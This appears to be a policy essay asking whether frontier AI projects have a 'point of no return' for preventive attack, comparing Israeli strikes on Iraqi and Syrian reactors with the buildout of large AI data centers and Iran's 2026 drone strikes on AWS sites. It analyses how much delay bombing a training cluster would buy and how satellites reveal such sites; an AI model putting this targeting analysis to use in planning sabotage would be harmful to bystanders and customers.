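# Possible points of no return in frontier AI projects, compared with the fueling of a nuclear reactor

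## Why fueling a reactor was a deadline, and what an AI equivalent would need

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Israel has bombed several foreign nuclear reactors for this purpose, including Osirak, outside Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, and al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in northeastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. Neither of these two had started running, and Israeli leaders treated startup as the last moment to act. Strategists now discuss similar attacks on frontier AI projects, the efforts to build the most capable AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

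A government considering such an attack, or afraid of suffering one, would want to know whether AI development has a point of no return like the fueling of a reactor. After that point, an outside attack could no longer stop a project, or could do so only with much more difficulty or harm. Some critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that AI has any clear threshold. Fueling changed less than people tend to remember, so judging whether AI has an equivalent requires some care about what it did change.

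### What changed when a reactor started

A reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but the reaction fills it with fragments of split atoms, many of them intensely radioactive. Bombing an unfueled reactor would wreck the building, but bombing one that has run for weeks can also throw these fragments into the air or a nearby river. "Fueling" is therefore a slightly loose name for the deadline, since the danger builds up as the reactor runs. Iraq already had some fuel before the raid. France had shipped it about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

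In its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), the Government of Israel said it had timed its bombing of the reactor to avoid a radioactive hazard. It said its sources had given two possible dates for the start of operations, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. Once the reactor was "hot", according to the letter, no Israeli government could contemplate bombing it, because the fallout over Baghdad would hurt tens of thousands of residents.

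There is some reason to doubt that figure. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the wreck in December 1982, rejected the claim that a strike on the running reactor would have spread fallout over the city. Coalition aircraft bombed two other reactors at the same site, Tuwaitha, during the 1991 Gulf War. Archie Hamilton, answering in Parliament for the British defence ministry, thought significant contamination beyond the immediate area "very unlikely" (Hansard, 1991). Those reactors were smaller than Osirak, so their bombing is only limited evidence about a strike on it.

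Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that destroying the al-Kibar reactor once it was running would endanger millions of people by contaminating the Euphrates. The military recommended a strike by September or October 2007. Ori Wertman's *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (2022) reconstructs the argument that followed. Ehud Barak, who became defense minister that June, suggested that Israel could destroy an operating reactor too, and claimed it would have done so if it had discovered the reactor after it had started running. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert replied that this might be true, but that the world would then have blamed Israel for not striking earlier, while the reactor was still cold. They disagreed about the consequences of striking a running reactor, not about whether it was physically possible.

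Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, is more absolute, writing in *The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin, 2018) that an attack on a reactor is only possible before it is hot. He adds that an attack is easy early in construction, but few outsiders accept at that stage that it is justified, and the reactor is running by the time they would.

Even after a reactor started, a bomb was still at least months away. A plutonium bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, which forms slowly inside a working reactor and which technicians must then extract. Reiter collects the estimates of what Osirak could have made in a year: 1 kilogram according to the CIA, 2 according to the Iraqis, 4 according to the French and 8 according to the Israelis. If a bomb takes 5 kilograms, producing enough plutonium would have taken between just under eight months and five years. The US Congressional Research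 Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely for a single warhead. All these estimates assumed that Iraq could evade inspection, but making enough plutonium for a bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site. Al-Kibar's design was more worrying. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* gives its alleged capacity as one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year, though Syria has always denied that the building was a reactor. Even there, the attacker's deadline came well before any weapon could exist.

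### Three ways a window can close

Fueling the reactor was the deadline for attacking it because an attack after that would have been more harmful to bystanders. The building was still as easy to hit, and hitting it would still have deprived the owner of a reactor.

A target can also become too hard to attack. Iran's Fordow plant, inside a mountain near Qom, enriches uranium, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In November 2011 Barak told CNN that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's program. The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* reported his view that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by adding redundancy, spreading the work over more sites and hiding parts of it.

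This immunity depends on who is attacking. The United States had heavier bombs than Israel and the aircraft to carry them, so its window would stay open much longer. According to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the quarrel between the two governments, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told Barak that Israel could only give Iran "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". The allies also disagreed about which threshold counted. Israel's was the point at which Iran, with its program dispersed and hardened, could build a bomb quickly if it chose to, while President Obama's was Iran actually building one. American bombers struck Fordow in June 2025, nearly thirteen years after Barak's window was supposed to close.

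In *What is the zone of immunity?*, written in 2012 for the British defense institute RUSI, Shashank Joshi made the sharpest objection to the idea at the time. People defined the zone as the point past which an attack could not "derail" Iran's nuclear program. If derailing meant ending the program for good, Iran was already immune, since the top US general expected an Israeli attack to delay it and probably not destroy it. If derailing meant delay, the definition had to include how much. Joshi also asked what was changing to make Iran immune. Fordow lay an estimated 80 metres underground, and he found almost no evidence that Iran was strengthening it. The number of enrichment centrifuges installed there had doubled to 2,140 since May, but he found it hard to see why the additional 1,076 would make a qualitative difference to an attack. He concluded that the zone was primarily a rhetorical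 device, useful for persuading allies to tighten sanctions. *Restraining an Ally* gives some support to this reading, since it describes how Israel deliberately let Washington infer that an attack might be imminent in order to gain leverage. A claimed point of no return can be a bargaining move, and the claim is easier to check when the person making it specifies an event and an amount of delay.

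The window for an attack can also close when destroying the building would no longer undo what the project has achieved. The raid on Osirak, for example, left Iraq's scientists with everything they had learned, and Saddam Hussein afterwards brought a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from imprisonment to work on the program. By Reiter's figures, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Similarly, once a state has moved plutonium or enriched uranium to a hidden site, destroying the plant that made it leaves the state with the material.

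### Seeing the step and dating it

A deadline helps outsiders only if they can see the step that sets it and predict when that step will happen. The reactors met one of these conditions better than the other.

Osirak passed both tests. Iraq had bought it openly from France, foreign technicians worked there, and Israel had its two start dates, two months apart. Al-Kibar nearly failed the visibility test. Michael Herzog, the defense minister's chief of staff at the time, writes in *Israel's 2007 Strike on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018) that Syria had been building the reactor for about five years before Israel found it, and that it was close to becoming hot. Once Israel knew about the site, it could more easily estimate when the reactor would start. A reactor needs cooling water, and in early June 2007 the security cabinet learned that two canals were under construction between the building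 and the river. By the end of August, soil samples from the site had shown tiny traces of uranium. In Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018), Yadlin calls the period "a race against time", and the pace of construction determined when Israel would strike.

AI projects may be harder to track. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to predict or monitor precisely how fast anyone is approaching artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks and can improve itself. He adds that leaders' beliefs about the pace matter more for deterrence than the pace itself. His point is about capability, which satellites can't photograph, but they can photograph some of the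 steps toward it, such as the construction of power lines.

### Counting the delay

What an attacker gets for the price is time. The delay bought, meaning how much later a project reaches its goal because of an attack, has two parts:

*delay bought = time to replace what was destroyed + time to redo lost work*

A step is a point of no return to the extent that taking it sharply reduces this delay or sharply increases the downsides of attacking, including harm to bystanders, retaliation and political condemnation. Iran's slow accumulation of centrifuges doesn't fit this definition, because it made an attack somewhat less useful each month but no single month stood out.

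Fueling the Osirak reactor was a deadline only because it raised the expected harm to bystanders from an attack. By the Israeli government's estimate, the number of people harmed would have risen from roughly zero to tens of thousands once the reactor started. The delay an attack would cause hardly changed, because a replacement would have taken about as long to build whether Israel bombed the reactor in June or in October.

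The formula assumes that the project resumes by the same route and with the same effort, but Iraq changed both. France declined to rebuild the reactor. In 1985 Iraq began a secret project to build its own, which never got beyond theoretical studies, and most of the effort went into enriching uranium instead. In 1990 Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994. This is why people who agree on the facts still disagree about how long the raid delayed Iraq. Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter thinks the raid caused no substantial delay and may have sped Iraq up, because inspectors would probably have caught any attempt to make plutonium at Osirak, whereas nobody was inspecting the secret program. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult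 technical route. A decade after the attack, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability.

Yadlin defends the strikes by arguing that they halted both programs for much longer than the few years an engineer would have predicted. He credits this partly to circumstances that drew attention and resources elsewhere, and expects the 2003 Iraq war and the Syrian civil war to keep the programs from resuming for decades. But an attacker cannot count on a later war to prevent a program from resuming. The formula is better read as an engineering estimate of how long an attack delays a project that otherwise continues as before. A shorter route or a larger budget can reduce the delay, and political collapse can extend it.

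### The stages of an AI project

This estimate could be applied to many more parts of an AI project than of a reactor. According to Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, the possible targets of preventive attack include laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who work on them. These targets matter at different stages of the project.

A frontier AI project begins with chips, specialized processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. A developer buys or rents tens of thousands or more and links them into a training cluster so that they can train one model together. The cluster sits in a data center with its own cooling and a very large electricity supply. Connecting the data center, or part of it, to working power is called energization, and the chips there can't run until it happens.

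Pretraining comes next, and is the first and usually longest stage of training. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. The cluster feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, the model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode much of the information in the text. One continuous period of this training is called a training run, and it lasts from days to months.

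A standard rule of thumb for estimating the length of a training run is that it takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model with one trillion such weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in about 35 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would take almost a year.

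Chips fail often in a run of this size, so the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume. A checkpoint holds the weights plus other values the training program needs to continue, and can be several times the size of the weights alone. Because a checkpoint is only data, the developer can keep a copy in another building or country.

Next comes post-training, which adds skills and shapes behavior. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers can post-train the same pretrained model repeatedly and release several versions along the way.

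Training produces a final set of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights make a two-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary storage drive. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. One copy needs a tiny fraction of the chips that training took, though serving millions of users takes many copies. Some of those copies can also work on designing and training the next model. Doing this with little or no human help is called automated AI research.

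The result of the delay formula depends heavily on what survives. Suppose an attack destroys the 100,000-chip cluster on day 30 of its 35-day run, and rebuilding it would take a year.

| What the developer still has | Time to replace | Time to redo | Delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 30 days | about 13 months |
| Yesterday's checkpoint, stored elsewhere | 12 months | 1 day | about 12 months |
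| An equal cluster, available in a week, but no checkpoint | 7 days | 30 days | about 37 days |
| An equal cluster, available in a week, and yesterday's checkpoint | 7 days | 1 day | about 8 days |

In this example, spare chips matter far more than saved work. A surviving checkpoint shortens a 13-month delay by a month, which an attacker might not care about. If the developer has a second cluster, the checkpoint cuts the delay from five weeks to one. If the same attack comes a week after the run ends, and a copy of the weights exists elsewhere, it does not delay that model's pretraining. The owner still loses the capacity to train the next model, and perhaps to run this one at scale.

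## Powering up a large training cluster

Powering up the cluster is the stage of an AI project that looks most like starting a reactor. Two large examples are SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would give the same output. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a site profile last updated in August 2026, puts the Memphis site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, with computing equipment that draws about 946 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese campus at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals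 about China's compute gap*, expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

### Two sites that opened in stages

Both sites started up in stages. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of when each part began working, counted from the start of land clearing.

| Site | Date | Months since land clearing | H100-equivalents running | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | 8 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
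| | April 2026 | 13 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| | June 2026 | 16 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| | February 2027 (projected) | 24 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |
| Horinger | June 2025 | 20 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| | May 2026 | 31 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| | August 2026 | 34 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| | December 2026 (projected) | 38 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| | February 2028 (projected) | 52 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Colossus 2 had a head start because one of its buildings was already standing when xAI, Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX, began clearing the land next to it in February 2025. By early September the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but several of the gas turbines meant to power it were not yet fully connected. The turbines are just over the state border in Mississippi. By 19 October they looked connected, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster, of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, to around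 then. Another 110,000 processors of a newer type followed by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by mid-June, when the roof of a third building was still only half finished.

Going from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) in sixteen months is fast. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation.

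Huawei's contractors cleared land for three zones at Horinger in October 2023 and then brought the buildings into use out of numerical order. Building 1 was running by June 2025. In a different zone, Building 4 was running by May 2026 and Building 5 by August 2026. Building 3 was still an empty plot in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects Building 2 to start running in December.

The high-voltage power line came late at Colossus 2. On 29 November 2026, Musk posted that the site was being connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electricity supplier, for almost 1 GW of additional power. The first cluster had by then been running on other sources for about thirteen months. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the supplier has not given a date or a capacity for the new link, and its last documented approval was for a little over 100 MW. A foreign government that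 relied on the high-voltage line as the sign of startup would have been about a year late.

### How much outsiders can see

Computing equipment turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and large cooling units sit outdoors where satellites can photograph them. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the units at Horinger and concluded that four of its buildings could together support 286 MW of computing. They left out the northern zone, whose nearly identical buildings have far too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the wider Horinger district, which reduces the estimate for the four buildings to about 216 MW, including 170 MW for the three in use.

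Estimating the number of chips from the power supply takes more guesswork. Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened, assuming that chips take about that long to go from sale to use. They estimated roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100, so the newer chips come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the older ones make up the rest of the total. The 90% confidence interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the estimate for Colossus 2 were exactly right, Horinger could have anywhere from 3% to 13% as much computing power.

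Epoch relies on indirect evidence to tell whether a building is running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored ghost images in the picture. Epoch also looks for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and the absence of cranes. These clues help distinguish a working building from an unfinished one, but they don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

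Company statements about power capacity can be unreliable. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but satellite images suggested that it had cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The figures in SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, are closer to outside estimates. They add up to at least 830 MW of server power by June 2026. Epoch AI separately calculated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines.

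Official records have gaps too. Groups that sued xAI over its Mississippi turbines in April 2026 believed there were 33 on the site. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises against relying on permits and company publications alone, and recommends imagery as an independent check.

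A site this large is therefore about as visible as Osirak was, and outsiders can date its stages to within a few months. Epoch AI dates each construction milestone to the earliest point a site could have reached it, so the true date may be later. Israel had a similar margin of uncertainty for Osirak. Colossus 2 roughly meets the two conditions that made a reactor's startup usable as a deadline, but it lacks a reason for the deadline.

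### What changes when the power comes on

Powering up a data center creates no hazard comparable to a reactor's fallout. An attack the day after would cause the same delay as an attack the day before, because the chips would take just as long to replace and there would not yet be any training to redo.

If anything, the delay from an attack grows as the site fills up, because there is more to replace. Epoch AI's estimate of the capital invested in Colossus 2 rose from $9.1 billion in October 2025 to $35.8 billion in June 2026. Israel had a reason to attack Osirak before the reactor started. A government that wanted to set back an AI project would have some reason to wait, because each month of construction would put more of the project's chips in one place. Waiting would also have a drawback, since the chips already running could be training a model in the meantime.

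Powering up a data center is also reversible. A reactor that has run for weeks stays radioactive after it shuts down, whereas a data center that loses power just has idle chips. In May 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP asked a court for an emergency order to shut down the Mississippi turbines, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview. A judge could in principle have cut power to the world's largest AI data center without damaging its chips.

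The number of people who depend on the site rises after the power comes on. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceX's own AI division, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, a rival AI developer whose use was due to begin in June 2026. An attack in October 2025 would mainly have hurt the owner. By summer 2026, an attack could also have interrupted services that other companies sell to the public. Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers offer some evidence of this kind of harm.

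Disruption to customers is the closest thing to fallout from an attack on a data center, but it depends more on contracts and customer traffic than on electricity. It builds up gradually, and a customer with chips elsewhere can move. An attack would have much larger consequences from the start, since bombing a building in Memphis would be an attack on the United States whether or not anybody was using the computers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. For people who want sabotage to remain a usable threat, Delaney suggests building data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure. A site's location and customers would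 then affect the consequences of an attack more than whether it has power.

### Training before the site is finished

A government might accept all this and still want to act before a cluster reaches full power, because it believes only the complete cluster can train the model it fears. That could be too late, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a training run needs 100 gigawatt-days, meaning the energy that a 1 GW cluster uses in 100 days. The developer is building a 1 GW site that comes online in four equal blocks, on days 0, 90, 180 and 270. It starts training on the first block and adds each new one as it arrives:

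- Days 0 to 90: 0.25 GW × 90 days = 22.5 gigawatt-days
- Days 90 to 180: 0.5 GW × 90 days = 45 gigawatt-days, for a total of 67.5
- From day 180: the remaining 32.5 gigawatt-days ÷ 0.75 GW = about 43 days

The run ends around day 223, almost seven weeks before the last block has power. Waiting for more blocks before starting would only postpone the end:

| Training starts | Blocks running at the start | Training ends |
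|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1 | about day 223 |
| Day 90 | 2 | about day 253 |
| Day 180 | 3 | about day 303 |
| Day 270 | 4 | day 370 |

The example assumes that every block has equally efficient chips, that the developer devotes the whole site to this one run, and that it can add chips partway through without losing time. The last assumption is the most generous. Adding chips usually means processing more text at each step, which helps only up to a point, and new hardware tends to fail often in its first weeks. But the first three blocks could supply 135 gigawatt-days by day 270, so the run would still finish before the fourth block came online even if a quarter of that capacity were wasted.

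The same calculation with Epoch AI's dates for Colossus 2 gives a similar result. A 100-gigawatt-day run that began on the first cluster on 19 October 2025 would have used about 40 gigawatt-days by 6 April 2026 and 75 by 15 June, and finished around 12 July. A developer that waited for June's full capacity would have finished in late September. Nothing suggests that SpaceX devoted the whole site to one run, but if it had, it could have finished the run months before the third building or the new grid connection was ready.

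Gigawatt-days are a fair measure of training only when the chips are similar. Each megawatt supports about 1,175 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 and about 475 at Horinger. A run that takes 100 gigawatt-days at Colossus 2 would therefore need about 250 at Horinger, where the three buildings now running would take roughly four years to finish it. A red line set in megawatts would be much stricter for Huawei than for SpaceX.

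### Moving out of reach

A cluster could still have the kind of point of no return that Barak feared at Fordow if its owner could put it somewhere an attack would fail, such as underground. Hendrycks and colleagues object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that burying a data center would be very expensive and that existing ones would be hard to retrofit. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of MAIM, adds that data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat.

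The heat seems to me the stronger objection, given the figures for Colossus 2.

A plant like Fordow's needs very little electricity compared with Colossus 2, which has to get rid of nearly a gigawatt of heat using long rows of large fans in the open air. Putting Colossus 2 underground would protect the chips, but it would still need similar cooling equipment at the surface, so much of the plant would remain exposed and visible.

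Burial would also take time, and the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If tunneling added 14 months to a project, the largest sites above ground would, at that rate, grow fourfold during the delay. Delaney argues that even if the United States could protect its data centers from attack, the time, effort and money involved might let China catch up.

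The other option is to spread a training run over several sites. This is difficult because chips that train one model together have to keep combining their results. Suppose two distant sites exchange a two-byte correction for each of a trillion weights. Each exchange is two terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds over a 10-terabit-per-second link. If a training step lasts ten seconds, the sites lose a noticeable share of their time by exchanging corrections after every step. They lose almost none if they exchange only after every hundred steps, though the model may learn somewhat less from each step.

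Developers have been doing some of this for years. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. In December 2025, China switched on a computing network that links 40 cities across 1,243 miles. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a company that sells data center services, repeats the claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. If that held for frontier training, a 100-day run would take about 102 days. But this figure is weak evidence about training efficiency, which depends on what the sites compute and how often they communicate, and it does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

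If dispersal does work, it greatly reduces the delay an attack can cause. Suppose a run is spread evenly over five sites and has 50 days left when an attack destroys one of them. The other four have 80% of the capacity, so they need 62.5 days to finish, a delay of 12.5 days. If the same run were on a single site, the attack could delay it by a year.

Companies are also acquiring spare sites for ordinary commercial reasons. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) counts 3.6 GW of SpaceX capacity under construction across several locations. When this is finished, the buildings now running at Colossus 2 will be roughly a fifth of the total. Even if SpaceX never trains one model across all the sites, it could move an interrupted run from one to another. As with Iran's centrifuges, though, no single addition marks the point of no return.

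### Drawing the line earlier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, thinks states should stop looking for a threshold late in an AI project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) starts from a checklist for successful deterrence. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the act that brings a response: a rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor the line, and it must be able to communicate the line clearly.

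MIRI argues that lines based on what a model can do don't meet these conditions. Even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and post-training can add abilities after an evaluation. A foreign government has to judge these abilities from a distance. It could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, but MIRI calls this circular because the government would need the inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the line that justifies the threat. MIRI therefore suggests drawing lines at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centers. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the aim would be to prevent its development rather than interrupt it near the end.

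Epoch AI's work supports part of this case. A few researchers used commercial satellite images to find large clusters on two continents and track them building by building, which nobody can do for a model's abilities. But their estimates of computing power are imprecise. A red line at 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall well inside the uncertainty interval for Horinger, so a government with only these estimates could not tell whether Huawei had crossed it. An intelligence agency presumably has better sources, but it would also have to persuade other governments.

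If training across several sites works, a developer could also get around a limit on the computing power concentrated at one site by keeping each site below it and linking them. The term "one site" is imprecise. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them.

Drawing the line at chip fabrication avoids that difficulty, since every chip has to come from a factory, wherever its owner installs it. Supply is also a constraint, at least in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire 2028 domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. But a line at the factory would not cover chips already sold. According to the estimates that Cottier and Bye use, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the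 end of March 2026. Those chips amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2.

Both of MIRI's lines would also have to apply when the leading companies are already far past any modest limit. Colossus 2's predecessor reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. A limit at that level would now require American companies to dismantle or idle much of what they have built, while Chinese companies would have to give up far less. An early line also faces the problem Yadlin described, that few outsiders accept an early attack as justified. A half-built data center looks even less threatening than a half-built reactor, because most of its possible uses are ordinary.

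Delaney points out that wherever the line is, a country can add computing capacity and lengthen its training runs in steps too small for any one of them to provoke a response. MIRI worries about the same tactic, known as salami slicing, in connection with automated AI research. Some additions of computing capacity have been large. Colossus 2 doubled in April 2026 and again in June, and each addition was larger than three Horingers. Averaged over the industry, though, a doubling every seven months is growth of about 10% a month, and the record for largest cluster has moved between several companies. A government that tolerated last month's largest cluster would have to justify threatening war over one that was 10% larger.

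Delaney also gives two reasons why this might not defeat deterrence. First, a threat can work without a precise trigger. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Delaney thinks Russia is still more cautious than it would be if it knew incursions would go unpunished. Second, a state could reveal its limits gradually, by responding to a rival's buildout with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate before anything worse. Neither reply relies on a point of no return. The threatening state would still have to decide when to act, and no particular day in the construction schedule is the obvious choice.

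## Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out servers, storage and databases over the internet. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on Gulf states that host American bases. According to Reuters, as cited in Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, the UAE strike was the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center.

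The data centers were general-purpose cloud sites, and Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. But the strikes provide evidence for estimating how long an attack would delay one, which depends on how long a damaged data center stays out of use and how much of its contents survives. There was very little wartime evidence about either before 2026.

### How the two regions failed

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. The UAE region has three zones. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that availability zones are physically separate and that AWS designs them to back each other up.

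At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, a fire started in zone 2 of the UAE region. In a notice quoted by 404 Media, Amazon said that unspecified "objects" had struck the data center and that the fire department had shut off its power and generators. The backup design worked at first. In a notice from the same day, carried by the outage tracker IsDown (2026), Amazon said most services had shifted away from zone 2 and were recovering.

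The region had continued to work after losing one of its three zones, but then zone 3 failed too. By midday on 2 March, TahawulTech reported, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, and the storage and database services had high error rates. Servers already running in zone 1 mostly kept going.

In Bahrain, a drone struck close to one facility. AWS posted its first notice of trouble there on the morning of 2 March, and for most of that day it described the problem as a "localized power issue". It confirmed drone strikes in both Bahrain and the UAE about 36 hours after the fire in the UAE began. Fortune (2026) reported three damaged facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

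More drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region later in March, and the whole region went offline when a second zone failed. Amazon dates that failure to April. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the status log of a database company that runs on AWS, suggests that serious trouble began earlier. On 26 March MongoDB warned that customers could no longer modify their Bahrain databases, and by 1 April those databases had stopped working.

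Amazon's public estimates of the recovery time for Bahrain kept getting longer. The entries for 2 and 3 March come from Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which preserves the timestamped notices. The later entries come from Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) and Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

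| Date | What Amazon expected in Bahrain |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:03 UTC | Recovery in "many hours" |
| 2 March, 14:23 UTC | Recovery in at least a day |
| 3 March, 11:10 UTC | No estimate |
| 30 April | Recovery in several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in the region; next update in early 2027 |

The labels in outage trackers make the disruption look much shorter. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, nine days before Amazon said recovery would take months. MongoDB marked its incident as resolved on 3 September, but said in the same notice that the problem was continuing and that it had used the label to tidy up its status page.

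### Hardware, service and information

The strikes caused three kinds of loss, and each matters differently to someone planning or fearing an attack. The loss of buildings and chips determines how long the owner needs to replace them. The loss of stored information determines how much work the owner has to redo. The loss of service mostly hurts customers, who are bystanders, and adds less to the owner's delay.

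The hardware loss is the hardest to estimate, because Amazon has published no total. JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* describes an internal document, seen by Business Insider, about the first days. At one site, the damage had knocked out 14 racks of cloud servers and five other racks, and a few centimeters of water covered the floor. That is a small number compared with the first cluster at Colossus 2, which would fill about 1,500 racks at the 72 chips per rack that are standard for its processors. But the count covers only one site, and a rack that is offline may be undamaged.

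The time without the hardware is easier to bound. It is more than six months in both countries, though the full replacement time is unknown. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), an AFP report, says that Amazon cannot restart certain sites in either country. On 15 September, 198 days after the first fire, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and gave no completion date. Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, because Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to investors for January to March, shows that the whole company spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment in those three months, or about $490 million a day.

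How long customers lost service depended on whether they could switch to another region. Kong, whose software connects other firms' programs, moved its Middle East customers to a backup region. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the company had restored partial service by 21:35 UTC on 2 March, about 33 hours after the fire began, and that some of the AWS services it needed for the switch had only started working again that day. MongoDB told customers who already had copies of their data in several regions that they might notice little or no disruption.

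Customers who stayed had to wait much longer. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports that AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted at the end of April. Some customers' work was running normally, but Amazon said the region could not reliably support customers' applications and urged them to move out. AWS had no service in Bahrain.

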